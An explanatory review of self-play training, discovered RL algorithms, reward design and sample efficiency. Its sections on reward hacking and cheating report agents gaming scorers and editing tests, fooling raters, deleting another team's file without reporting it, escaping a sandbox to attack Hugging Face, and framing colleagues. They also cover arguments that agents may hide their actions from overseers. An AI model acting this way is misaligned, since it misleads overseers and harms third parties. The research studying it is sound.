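In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model both to write programming problems and to solve them. Each problem is built around a short Python program, an input and the output it gives. In deduction tasks, the solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output. In abduction tasks, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce that output. In induction tasks, it gets some input-output pairs and a short description and writes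 the program.

When the model acts as proposer, its prompt contains a few of its earlier problems and an instruction to write a different one. Python runs the program in the new problem, and the system keeps the problem only if the program finishes without an error, uses no forbidden packages and gives the same output twice. That output serves as the correct answer, so the proposer doesn't need to know it. In induction tasks, the system tests the solver's program on cases the solver has not seen, so a program that merely lists the known cases fails.

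If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise

The proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. The reward is highest for the hardest problems that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. If the solver makes eight attempts, the proposer gets 0.875 when one succeeds and 0.5 when four do.

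The same network plays both roles and learns from both rewards. The only example that people supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. The table shows the average of the models' coding and mathematics scores:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
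| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 in coding and from 23.9 to 39.1 in mathematics, although this training used only programming tasks. Its average across the two was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best model of the same size trained on human-written problems.

That comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Absolute Zero started from the coding version of Qwen2.5-7B and the rival started from the general version. Starting from the general version, Absolute Zero reached only 46.8, about the same as the 46.7 scored by Qwen's own instruction-following version of that model. Absolute Zero removes the need for human-written practice problems, but its results depend heavily on what the base model learned from human text. Working out what small programs do can hardly teach a model much new mathematics, so a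 good part of the improvement is probably sharpening.

Training the proposer contributed little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to follow its prompt, the average score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. They also found a worrying passage in the Llama model's reasoning, which described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They conclude that a system that sets its own tasks still needs oversight.

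### Tool use without human examples

*Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to agents that call tools. A generator writes a user's request, a list of available tools and the call that satisfies the request. A solver receives the request and the list and must produce the call. Early in training, the generator wrote one-sentence requests with a single tool. By the third round, it was writing requests such as booking a flight and a hotel, with the flight arriving before check-in.

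The generator and solver start as copies of one model and then train separately. When they shared weights instead, as in Absolute Zero, the final average score was 30.4, compared with 47.8 when they trained separately.

Tool-R0 gives the generator full marks for difficulty when the solver succeeds in 25% to 75% of its attempts, and gradually less outside that band. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) describes another common choice, a score that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. With eight attempts, the three rewards for difficulty are:

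| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero | Tool-R0 | Peak at one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

The score of a model with 1.5 billion weights across five benchmarks rose from 24.9 to 47.8. The same model scored between 43.6 and 46.1 when trained instead on one of four existing tool-use datasets. A model with 3 billion weights gained much less, from 44.0 to 48.5, whereas Absolute Zero helped larger models more. Freezing the generator lowered the score by 6.2 points, so training it mattered more than training the proposer did in Absolute Zero.

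Tool-R0 has a weaker check than Absolute Zero, because its reward does not depend on running the tools. A program checks that the generator's call names an available tool, fills in the required parameters and uses values that appear in the request. The system then keeps tasks on which the solver's answers agree with the generator's. A call therefore counts as correct if it passes the program's checks and two versions of the same model agree on it. People choose the mix of subjects, tools and number of calls, because a generator with only general instructions tends to write the same few kinds of task.

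### Proposers that game their reward

A reward for difficulty does not distinguish a hard problem from a broken one. *Skill Self-Play* reports that proposers trained only to hit medium difficulty frequently write ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. For example, a proposer could write a program that prints 0 or 1 at random. The solver can never predict the output more than half the time, so the task will always seem ideally difficult even though it teaches nothing. Running the program twice and comparing the outputs reveals the randomness only half the time.

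Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested what keeps such a loop stable, using a task in which the solver predicts a program's output. They switched on and off a filter that admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. They also compared two rewards for the solver. One came from the program's true output. The other came from agreement, meaning the share of the solver's 16 answers that were the same as the answer in question. They ran everything in Python and again in a tiny language whose programs always output one whole number:

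| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Off | True output | 0.002–0.006 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | 0.002–0.007 | 0.18–0.38 |

Without the filter, every Python training run collapsed. Under the agreement reward, the solver learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer every time, which earned almost full reward. Under the true reward, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output could change each time they were executed, so the solver had no stable answer to learn.

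When Pu and colleagues let just 5% of the failed programs through the filter, the gap between the agreement reward and true accuracy grew from 0.16 to 0.44. Test scores held up until a much larger share got through, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the wider gap.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. This seems right for Python, but the filter works by running programs, so even the agreement runs relied on an outside check. In the tiny language, where no output is ambiguous, a solver with a true reward did not collapse without the filter, but it hardly improved.

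Difficulty also only roughly predicts what a solver will learn from a task. *CompassPlay* (2026) instead rewards the proposer according to how a task changes the solver. Measuring difficulty takes a lot of compute, since the solver has to attempt every candidate task several times. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) replaces those attempts with a small probe that predicts a task's usefulness from the generator's internal signals.

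### Why the gains stop

Tool-R0's smaller models did best around the third round and then levelled off or got slightly worse, though the 3-billion-weight model was still improving after five rounds. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a mathematics model that trained on its own answers. Its score rose from 45.3 to 50.6 by the third round, then improved only slightly or fell.

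Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran six methods, including Absolute Zero, for 15 rounds each. With every method, accuracy rose, levelled off and then fell. They looked most closely at R-Zero, in which the solver's most common answer to a question counts as the correct one:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
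| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

This is worse than ordinary sharpening, which makes a model's outputs somewhat less varied but more accurate on a single attempt. Here the outputs became both less varied and less accurate.

Wang and colleagues explain the decline by a fall in "learnable information gain", a measure of how much a round's data differ from the last round's. They train a small language model on the old round's questions and answers, then use it to predict the new round's text. The cost of a text is the average of −ln p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the small model gave to each one. The gain, C, is the new round's average cost minus the old round's. If the small model fits the old round exactly,

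C = KL(Pₜ ‖ Pₜ₋₁) + H(Pₜ) − H(Pₜ₋₁)

Here Pₜ is the distribution of the new round's data, and Pₜ₋₁ is the distribution of the previous round's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution is from the old one, and the entropy H measures how varied each distribution is.

Suppose that 90% of the old round's problems were algebra and 10% geometry, and ignore all other differences between problems. An algebra problem scores −ln 0.9 = 0.11 and a geometry problem −ln 0.1 = 2.30, so the old round's average is 0.33. If the new round is half geometry, its average is 1.20 and the gain is 0.88. If the mix stays the same, the gain is zero. If the new round is all algebra, the gain is −0.22.

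In all six methods, C fell below a tenth of its first-round value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. Stopping once C had stayed that low for two rounds raised average accuracy from 39.0 to 46.3, less than a point below the best any stopping rule could have achieved.

The measure is useful for detecting when a loop has begun to repeat itself, but not for judging whether new material is worth learning. Random text is hard to predict, so a round of nonsense would count as a large gain.

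In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to separate reusable patterns from noise by estimating how much structure a model of limited size can extract from the data. In a loop like Absolute Zero's, this quantity fluctuated from round to round instead of growing. The solver eventually got worse, and the proposer's problems shrank to a few patterns.

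### Does a closed loop add any information?

There is a general argument that a model cannot keep improving on its own output. Let T be some facts about the world, W the model's weights and X the text it writes. The text depends on the facts only through the weights, apart from the random numbers used in sampling. Information theory then gives

I(T; X) ≤ I(T; W)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A model that trains only on its own text can't learn a fact about the world that its weights do not already contain.

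The inequality is correct, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to extract the information in the weights. The rules of Go determine the best move in every position, yet AlphaZero still had to play millions of games to become strong. Liu and colleagues make this point with functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A model can multiply two primes and use the product as a factoring problem with a known answer. By the inequality, this adds no information, but a model that learns to factor numbers this way gains a new ability.

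A checker changes the argument because its verdicts do not come from the weights. If the solver succeeds with probability s, one verdict carries on average

−s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when s is 0.5, about 0.08 when s is 0.01, and nothing when the solver always or never succeeds. This is another reason to prefer problems of intermediate difficulty. But a Python interpreter can only supply information about what programs do. No number of test runs will reveal a drug's side effects.

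The loop needs outside data for facts like that. After their loop stalled, Wang and colleagues added outside problems similar to those the model was getting wrong, and the average mathematics score rose from 53.6 to 55.7. Liu and colleagues suggest that the proposer should search for documents itself, guided by the solver's failures, and that the network should grow as the data get richer, but they have not built such a system.

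In most current work, only the tasks change. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that the environment or the checker stays fixed across these methods. Yu and colleagues found that studies of self-play in language models concentrate on subjects where answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and code.

### A learning rule that a machine discovered

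People designed Q-learning, PPO and GRPO by hand. Researchers at Google DeepMind automated this process in DiscoRL, published in *Nature* (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025). *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) describes an earlier version that several of them had worked on, which learned its rule in simple settings such as grid worlds.

A DiscoRL agent's network outputs action probabilities and also a list of predictions whose meaning nobody has fixed in advance. In DQN, the outputs are values and a formula supplies their targets. In DiscoRL, a second network, the meta-network, supplies the targets. Its inputs are the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and its outputs are the probabilities and predictions that the agent should move towards. The agent then takes an ordinary gradient step:

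θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ, η)

L measures the distance between the agent's outputs and their targets, θ is the agent's weights, and η is the meta-network's weights. At first, η is random, so the targets are useless.

To improve the rule, the system lets the agent make its updates, measures the return J that it then earns, and calculates how a small change in η would have changed that return. Because η affects the return only through the updated weights, the chain rule gives

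dJ/dη = dJ/dθ′ × dθ′/dη

The meta-gradient is the product of two factors. The first is how the return depends on the agent's weights, which a policy gradient can estimate. The second is how those weights depend on the learning rule. Calculating it requires differentiating through the agent's learning, which takes a lot of computation.

A toy version has one weight, θ, and a rule that adds one number, η, to it. Suppose the return is −(θ − 3)² and the agent starts at θ = 1. With η = 0.5, the weight becomes 1.5 and the return is −2.25. The meta-gradient is −2 × (1.5 − 3) × 1 = 3, so a larger η would increase the return. A step of size 0.1 raises η to 0.8. A new agent that starts at 1 and uses the new rule reaches 1.8, where the return is −1.44.

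In DiscoRL, η is a whole network, and hundreds of agents learn at once, each in its own environment. They share the meta-network, so a change to the rule has to help across many environments. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that each agent lived for between 20 million and 200 million steps before a new one replaced it.

Oh and colleagues discovered one rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. *Paper Notes: Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than any hand-designed rule's. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. The test used new agents but the same games on which the rule had been tuned, so the score is weak evidence of how well the rule transfers to other games.

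Tests in other environments are better evidence. Disco57 also performed well in ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Oh and colleagues then added both sets to the training environments and discovered a stronger rule, Disco103. They tested both rules in three more environments: Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The rules outperformed or were competitive with the best existing methods, and using more numerous and varied environments for discovery produced better rules. Some of the agents' predictions anticipated large rewards and changes in how random the policy would be.

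Gaspard's results suggest limits to this transfer. He used Disco103 to train small networks on six tasks for 4 million steps each, with the Atari games' memory contents as input instead of images. Disco103 beat DQN on Qbert (874 to 409) and Seaquest (441 to 389) but lost on the other four, including LunarLander (94 to 188). These conditions differ greatly from those in which the rule was discovered, and with five runs per task, some of the score differences are uncertain. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) also raises the question of whether a rule discovered by agents acting alone still works when an agent has a teammate that is also learning.

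People still chose or designed most of what surrounds the rule, including the environments and their rewards, the form of both networks, and the meta-gradient procedure. They also supplied the computing power for the search, which for Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores.

Gaspard tried to remove one of these contributions by replacing human-designed training games with 16 generated by random neural networks. The resulting learning rule did better than an untrained one on all 26 test games, six of which were made by people, but DQN still outperformed it on most of them. Gaspard had also designed the generator and used an algorithm related to DQN to select games that an agent could learn.

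DiscoRL is closer to the weak form of self-improvement in Yampolskiy's distinction, because the procedure that improves the learning rule never changes. Agents also don't improve their own rule in any lasting way, since the rule stays fixed once discovery ends and new agents use it as is.

### AI systems that help build their successors

A language model can also improve learning rules the way people do, by editing code. In *RLDISCOVER* (2026), language models propose changes to several parts of a working reinforcement learning program, and the system tests the results and develops the promising ones further. It therefore finds new reinforcement learning algorithms by search rather than by reinforcement learning. Testing candidates in stages cut the computation from an estimated 1,300 processor-hours to 87.

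AI companies now use language models for research on a much larger scale. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and it is harder to establish who "led" a project than who wrote code. Google DeepMind has made a stronger claim, attributing recent gains to recursive self-improvement.

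Claude's 26% share of the work does not measure how much it speeds up progress. If Claude finished its share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with projects that people lead, or smaller, since many experiments have to wait for computing power. METR's rough estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed is more direct evidence of acceleration.

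A loop that keeps accelerating would require each model to speed up work on the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of further improvements. Even a doubling of speed does not establish this. According to the survey by Wu and colleagues, nobody has yet shown it.

Reinforcement learning contributes to this work mainly by making the models better programmers, as it did with DeepSeek's models. The rest is largely engineering, in which models write code, run experiments and report results, and people decide what goes into the next model. Anthropic's figure measures how much research Claude leads, but a model can lead research without learning from how its successor turns out.

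Training a model directly on that outcome would resemble the environment Alexander imagined, in which a parent agent earns reward for the quality of its child. DiscoRL can do something similar because its agents are small and it can run hundreds of them at once. A leading language model takes months to train and test, so an agent that designed such models would receive only a few rewards a year.

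## Where does the reward come from, and what happens when it is wrong?

An agent that learns from reward gets better at whatever the reward measures. In Go, the rules supply the reward, and in formal mathematics a proof checker does. For most other work, someone has to build the reward, and there are five main ways to do so:

| Source of reward | What it can cover | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
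| Hand-written score | Games and simulators | The score measures something close to the goal instead of the goal |
| Automatic check | Mathematics, code | The check ignores everything it does not test, or the agent tampers with it |
| Model of human preferences | Anything people can compare | Answers that merely look good earn reward |
| AI judge with a rubric | Work with requirements that someone can list | The list leaves things out, or the agent fools the judge |
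| Measurement from the world | Anything with a measurable result | The result is slow to arrive, has other causes, or is easy to fake |

### Scores and automatic checks

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to keep circling the same few targets without finishing. Its boat kept catching fire, but OpenAI reported that the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

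Reward hacking occurs when an agent earns a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Automatic checks are harder to exploit than a game score, but unit tests cover only the cases their author thought of. An agent that can edit the test files may also replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

Checking the final answer does not show how the model reached it. Researchers often assume that a model trained with such checks relies on the reasoning it writes. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tested this assumption on 40 kinds of reasoning task in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They cut the model's reasoning short at each token, made the model answer from what was left, and measured how far its answer probabilities differed from those after the full reasoning. A difference near zero means the model had settled on its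 answer before it began to reason.

After training, a model with 3 billion weights relied less on its reasoning in 19 of the 40 tasks. In 17 tasks, the reasoning also became a poorer guide to the answer for a second model. The reward still improved accuracy, but anyone who read the reasoning to learn how the model solved these tasks would often have been misled. Yu and colleagues found two remedies: having the model first imitate a small set of good worked solutions, or adding rewards for reasoning that the model uses and that others can follow. The added rewards did not reduce accuracy.

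### Rewards learned from human preferences

Nobody can write a program that recognises a helpful answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect many such comparisons and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer o to a question q a score r(q, o). The usual assumption is that a person prefers the first of two answers with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Training minimises the pairwise loss

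L = −E[ ln σ( r(q, o⁺) − r(q, o⁻) ) ]

where o⁺ is the answer the person preferred and o⁻ is the other one.

Suppose the reward model scores two answers at 1.2 and 0.2. It predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If the person does, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person prefers the second, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and gradient descent moves the two scores towards each other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so raters don't have to agree on what counts as eight out of ten.

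Once trained, the reward model can score millions of answers that no person has read. This makes it practical to use human judgement in reinforcement learning, but the agent also learns from the raters' mistakes. In a 2017 experiment by OpenAI and DeepMind, people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the raters as if it was grasping it. Language models can similarly learn sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear.

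### Why does stronger optimisation make a flawed reward worse?

A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand may seem harmless, and with little optimisation it is. Suppose an agent writes n answers and submits the one with the highest score. For 999 answers in 1,000, the score equals the true quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw and gets a score of 1, though it is worthless. The averages for the submitted answer are:

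| Answers to choose from | Score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A larger search finds better legitimate answers at first, but those gains soon level off, while the chance of finding the exploit keeps rising. Training makes the problem worse than search alone, because each time the agent is rewarded for using an exploit, it becomes more likely to use it again.

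In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured this effect for learned rewards. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so a large reward model with 6 billion weights stood in for human raters. The team trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to predict the large model's preferences, then trained language models to score highly on the smaller reward models. As this training continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

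They described the large model's score by how far the language model had moved from where it started. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the two, the score gained was

best of n answers: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, for example, choosing the best of n answers helps most at d = 5, and by d = 10 the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more optimisation before the decline. A penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping early. Real raters also make systematic mistakes, which the experiment left out, so it probably understates the problem.

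### Rewards for work that no program can check

Much recent work on open-ended tasks replaces a single overall score with a rubric, a list of requirements that a language model checks one by one. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) uses rubrics to train models that build web applications. Some requirements concern the page as it loads, such as whether a button is present, and others concern how it responds to the user, such as whether a click opens a panel. A program earns reward for meeting a requirement regardless of how the model wrote it. But the reward is based on the source code, so a feature that looks right in the code but breaks in a browser might still earn reward.

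Rubrics can also improve training in subjects that already have automatic checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining automatic checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone. In mathematics, a rubric can penalise a false step that happens to lead to the right answer.

A model learns less from a fixed rubric as it improves. Suppose a rubric has five requirements worth one point each, and every answer in a GRPO group meets the same four. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score, which cancels those four points, so the model learns only from the fifth requirement. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adapts the rubric during training while trying to preserve the requirements that still separate good answers from bad. Across three types of video, the version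 that targeted flaws scored on average 3.82 points higher than training with matched static rubrics.

How a judge applies the rubric also matters. A judge that scores answers one at a time may give two good answers the same mark, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) warns that such scoring is easy to game and can make training collapse. Its judge instead compares answers in pairs, adapting its criteria to each pair under a general set of principles.

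*SARL* (2026) uses no judge or labels. It rewards reasoning whose steps form a "small-world" network, in which short paths connect closely linked clusters. On WildBench, a set of open-ended tasks, this raised a model's score from 29.9 to 40.3 with PPO and to 39.0 with GRPO. *SARL* takes the improvement as a sign that this structure captures a fundamental quality of thinking. That is a lot to infer from a benchmark that itself uses a language model as judge. With enough training, a model could probably learn to produce the structure without reasoning well.

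### How often do models cheat?

Current models differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, includes a test of agents on ordinary tasks. The result is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Some of the results are:

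| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. This is closer to recklessness than to fooling a scorer, so its cheating rates cover more than reward hacking in the narrow sense.

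Claude Opus 5.5's confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the table may be due to chance. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so the rate depends a good deal on how a developer trains each model. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

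Cheating is difficult to detect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to read each agent's reasoning and actions, and treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in programming tasks so that a program, rather than a language model, can detect when an agent uses one.

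Cheating can also do damage outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

### Does cheating in training spread to other behaviour?

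In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. They gave the models information about ways to cheat, either in the prompt or through invented documents in the training text, and then trained them with reinforcement learning on tasks where those cheats worked. One of the changes that reduced this wider misbehavior was "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The idea is that a model with permission to cheat does not learn to see itself as a rule-breaker.

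Outsiders could not check the result directly because Anthropic's models and training environments are private. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at AISI with four open models. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat in most training runs. With invented documents alone, the two Olmo models learned to cheat, but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

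The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. The Olmo models that learned from documents misbehaved in 5.7% to 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. Much of this came from a single test that gave models a chance to frame a colleague, which one model did 65% of the time. In two of the four models, the documents alone increased misbehaviour before any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not found. Some of the effect may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

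Inoculation prompting did not clearly help either. In one set of six runs, the worst results on two of the tests came from models trained with inoculation prompts. Golechha and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model made one model more likely to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, though they compared only a few runs. The spread evidently occurs in some models, but nobody can yet predict which ones.

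The more direct remedy is to stop rewarding the cheating. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that updated training environments probably reduced biased reasoning. It also warns that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

### Does reward become the agent's goal?

Some alignment researchers argue that an agent trained on reward does not necessarily want reward, and that assuming it does confuses the training signal with what the agent learns. In a policy gradient method, the reward is a number that scales the change to the weights, and the network need not receive it as an input. Training strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action, which may not involve a desire for reward. In one well-known experiment, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that, during training, was always at the right-hand end of the level. The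 agent learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there.

Reward doesn't have to become an agent's goal, but nothing prevents it from becoming one. A language model has learned about graders and training from text, so it can infer what is likely to earn reward. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in every training environment, while a habit such as running to the right is useful in only a few. Reinforcement learning across many environments could therefore favour models that work out what the grader rewards.

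Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, looked for this tendency in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. The first copy learned that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The second learned the reverse. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second uses it in 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points.

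The gap grew during reinforcement learning, while gaps between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. The model's beliefs about the grader also affected its honesty. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the early version's behaviour changed little.

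This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it thinks earns reward. It does not show that the model values reward for its own sake, because a model might also please its grader to protect some other aim, and the method cannot distinguish between these motives. Both create a similar practical danger, which is that the model may do well on a safety test because it believes the test rewards good behaviour.

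### Can users correct the reward?

Measurements from the world avoid the raters' mistakes, but no single measurement captures what a user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore propose computing the reward with a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs one number. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked.

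The user's feedback then adjusts the combination. If the agent recommends so much walking that the user reports exhaustion, the network could give more weight to sleep and less to steps. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. The lower level trains the agent to improve the measurements, and the upper level adjusts the reward to improve the user's feedback. A small amount of feedback could guide a large amount of learning this way.

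Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that a powerful agent could exploit every reward of this kind. It could raise the user's step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing the user to exercise. Byrnes argues that adjusting the weights on these signals doesn't help if every combination rewards something dangerous. The agent could also exploit the user's feedback, by pressuring or manipulating them into giving good ratings.

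Silver suggested in a podcast that an agent that understood human distress would change course before it covered the world in paperclips, though he acknowledged that much research remains to be done. Byrnes replies that an agent rewarded for fewer signs of distress could also earn that reward by suppressing the signs.

Developers now deal with such problems by watching the agent, switching it off and changing the reward. Byrnes expects this to work until agents plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle, at which point they may hide what they are doing. Even a correct reward might not be enough, because an agent with a critic chooses plans using the critic's estimates, which can be wrong about plans unlike any the agent has tried. People also act against their reward signals, for example by avoiding an addictive drug because they fear coming to want it.

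Byrnes limits the argument to future agents that learn mainly from reward, and accepts that today's language models get much of their behaviour from human text. The argument is persuasive about feedback that an agent can control. The claim that every possible reward in Silver and Sutton's scheme is dangerous is harder to assess, because it assumes an agent that can overpower its user and pursues the reward closely enough to try.

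In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes adds that reward functions are "written in code, not in natural language", so people cannot simply state what they mean. This is less of a problem when an AI judge gives the reward, because its rubric is in ordinary language, but the agent can then try to fool the judge. A reward that covered only the next hour would reduce an agent's motive to seize control, but Byrnes points out that the agent would then lack the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

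## Why does learning from reward need so much experience?

Even when the reward is correct, an agent usually needs far more practice than a person does. Most people pick up an Atari game within minutes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) calculated that Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, needed about 83 hours of play per game before its median score across 57 Atari games reached human level.

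Learning from reward is slow for three reasons. A reward carries little information. It may come after thousands of actions, with no indication of which ones mattered. And an agent cannot learn from a reward until it has found it.

### How much does one result teach?

A pass-or-fail result gives at most 1 bit of information, and about 0.08 bits if the agent succeeds once in 100 attempts. A labelled example gives −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the learner had assigned to the right answer. If p is 1 in 100, that is 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the 0.08 bits from the pass-or-fail result. A pass-or-fail result still gives at most 1 bit even if the attempt takes a month.

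Long episodes also make it harder to assign credit. Suppose an agent takes T actions per episode, luck adds or subtracts one point at each action, and one particular choice is worth an extra point. Chance then moves the total by about √T points. The agent needs about 16T episodes, half with that choice and half without, before the difference is twice its standard error. That means 1,600 episodes (160,000 actions) when T is 100, and 160,000 episodes (1.6 billion actions) when T is 10,000.

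A critic reduces this noise, but it has to learn its estimates from the same rewards. Discounting also reduces the noise, though it hides delayed effects. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its value.

None of this helps an agent that has never earned a reward. If there are two choices at each of 20 steps and only one path leads to a reward, an agent choosing at random needs about a million (2²⁰) attempts on average to find it. In the Atari game Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) notes that an agent acting at random will almost surely not score within 100,000 frames.

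### Bonuses for novelty

Many exploration methods give the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A simple bonus is β/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. A curiosity bonus instead rewards the agent for observations that it predicts badly. This can go wrong if something in the environment is random. For example, an agent may stay in front of a television that shows static because it never learns to predict the next picture.

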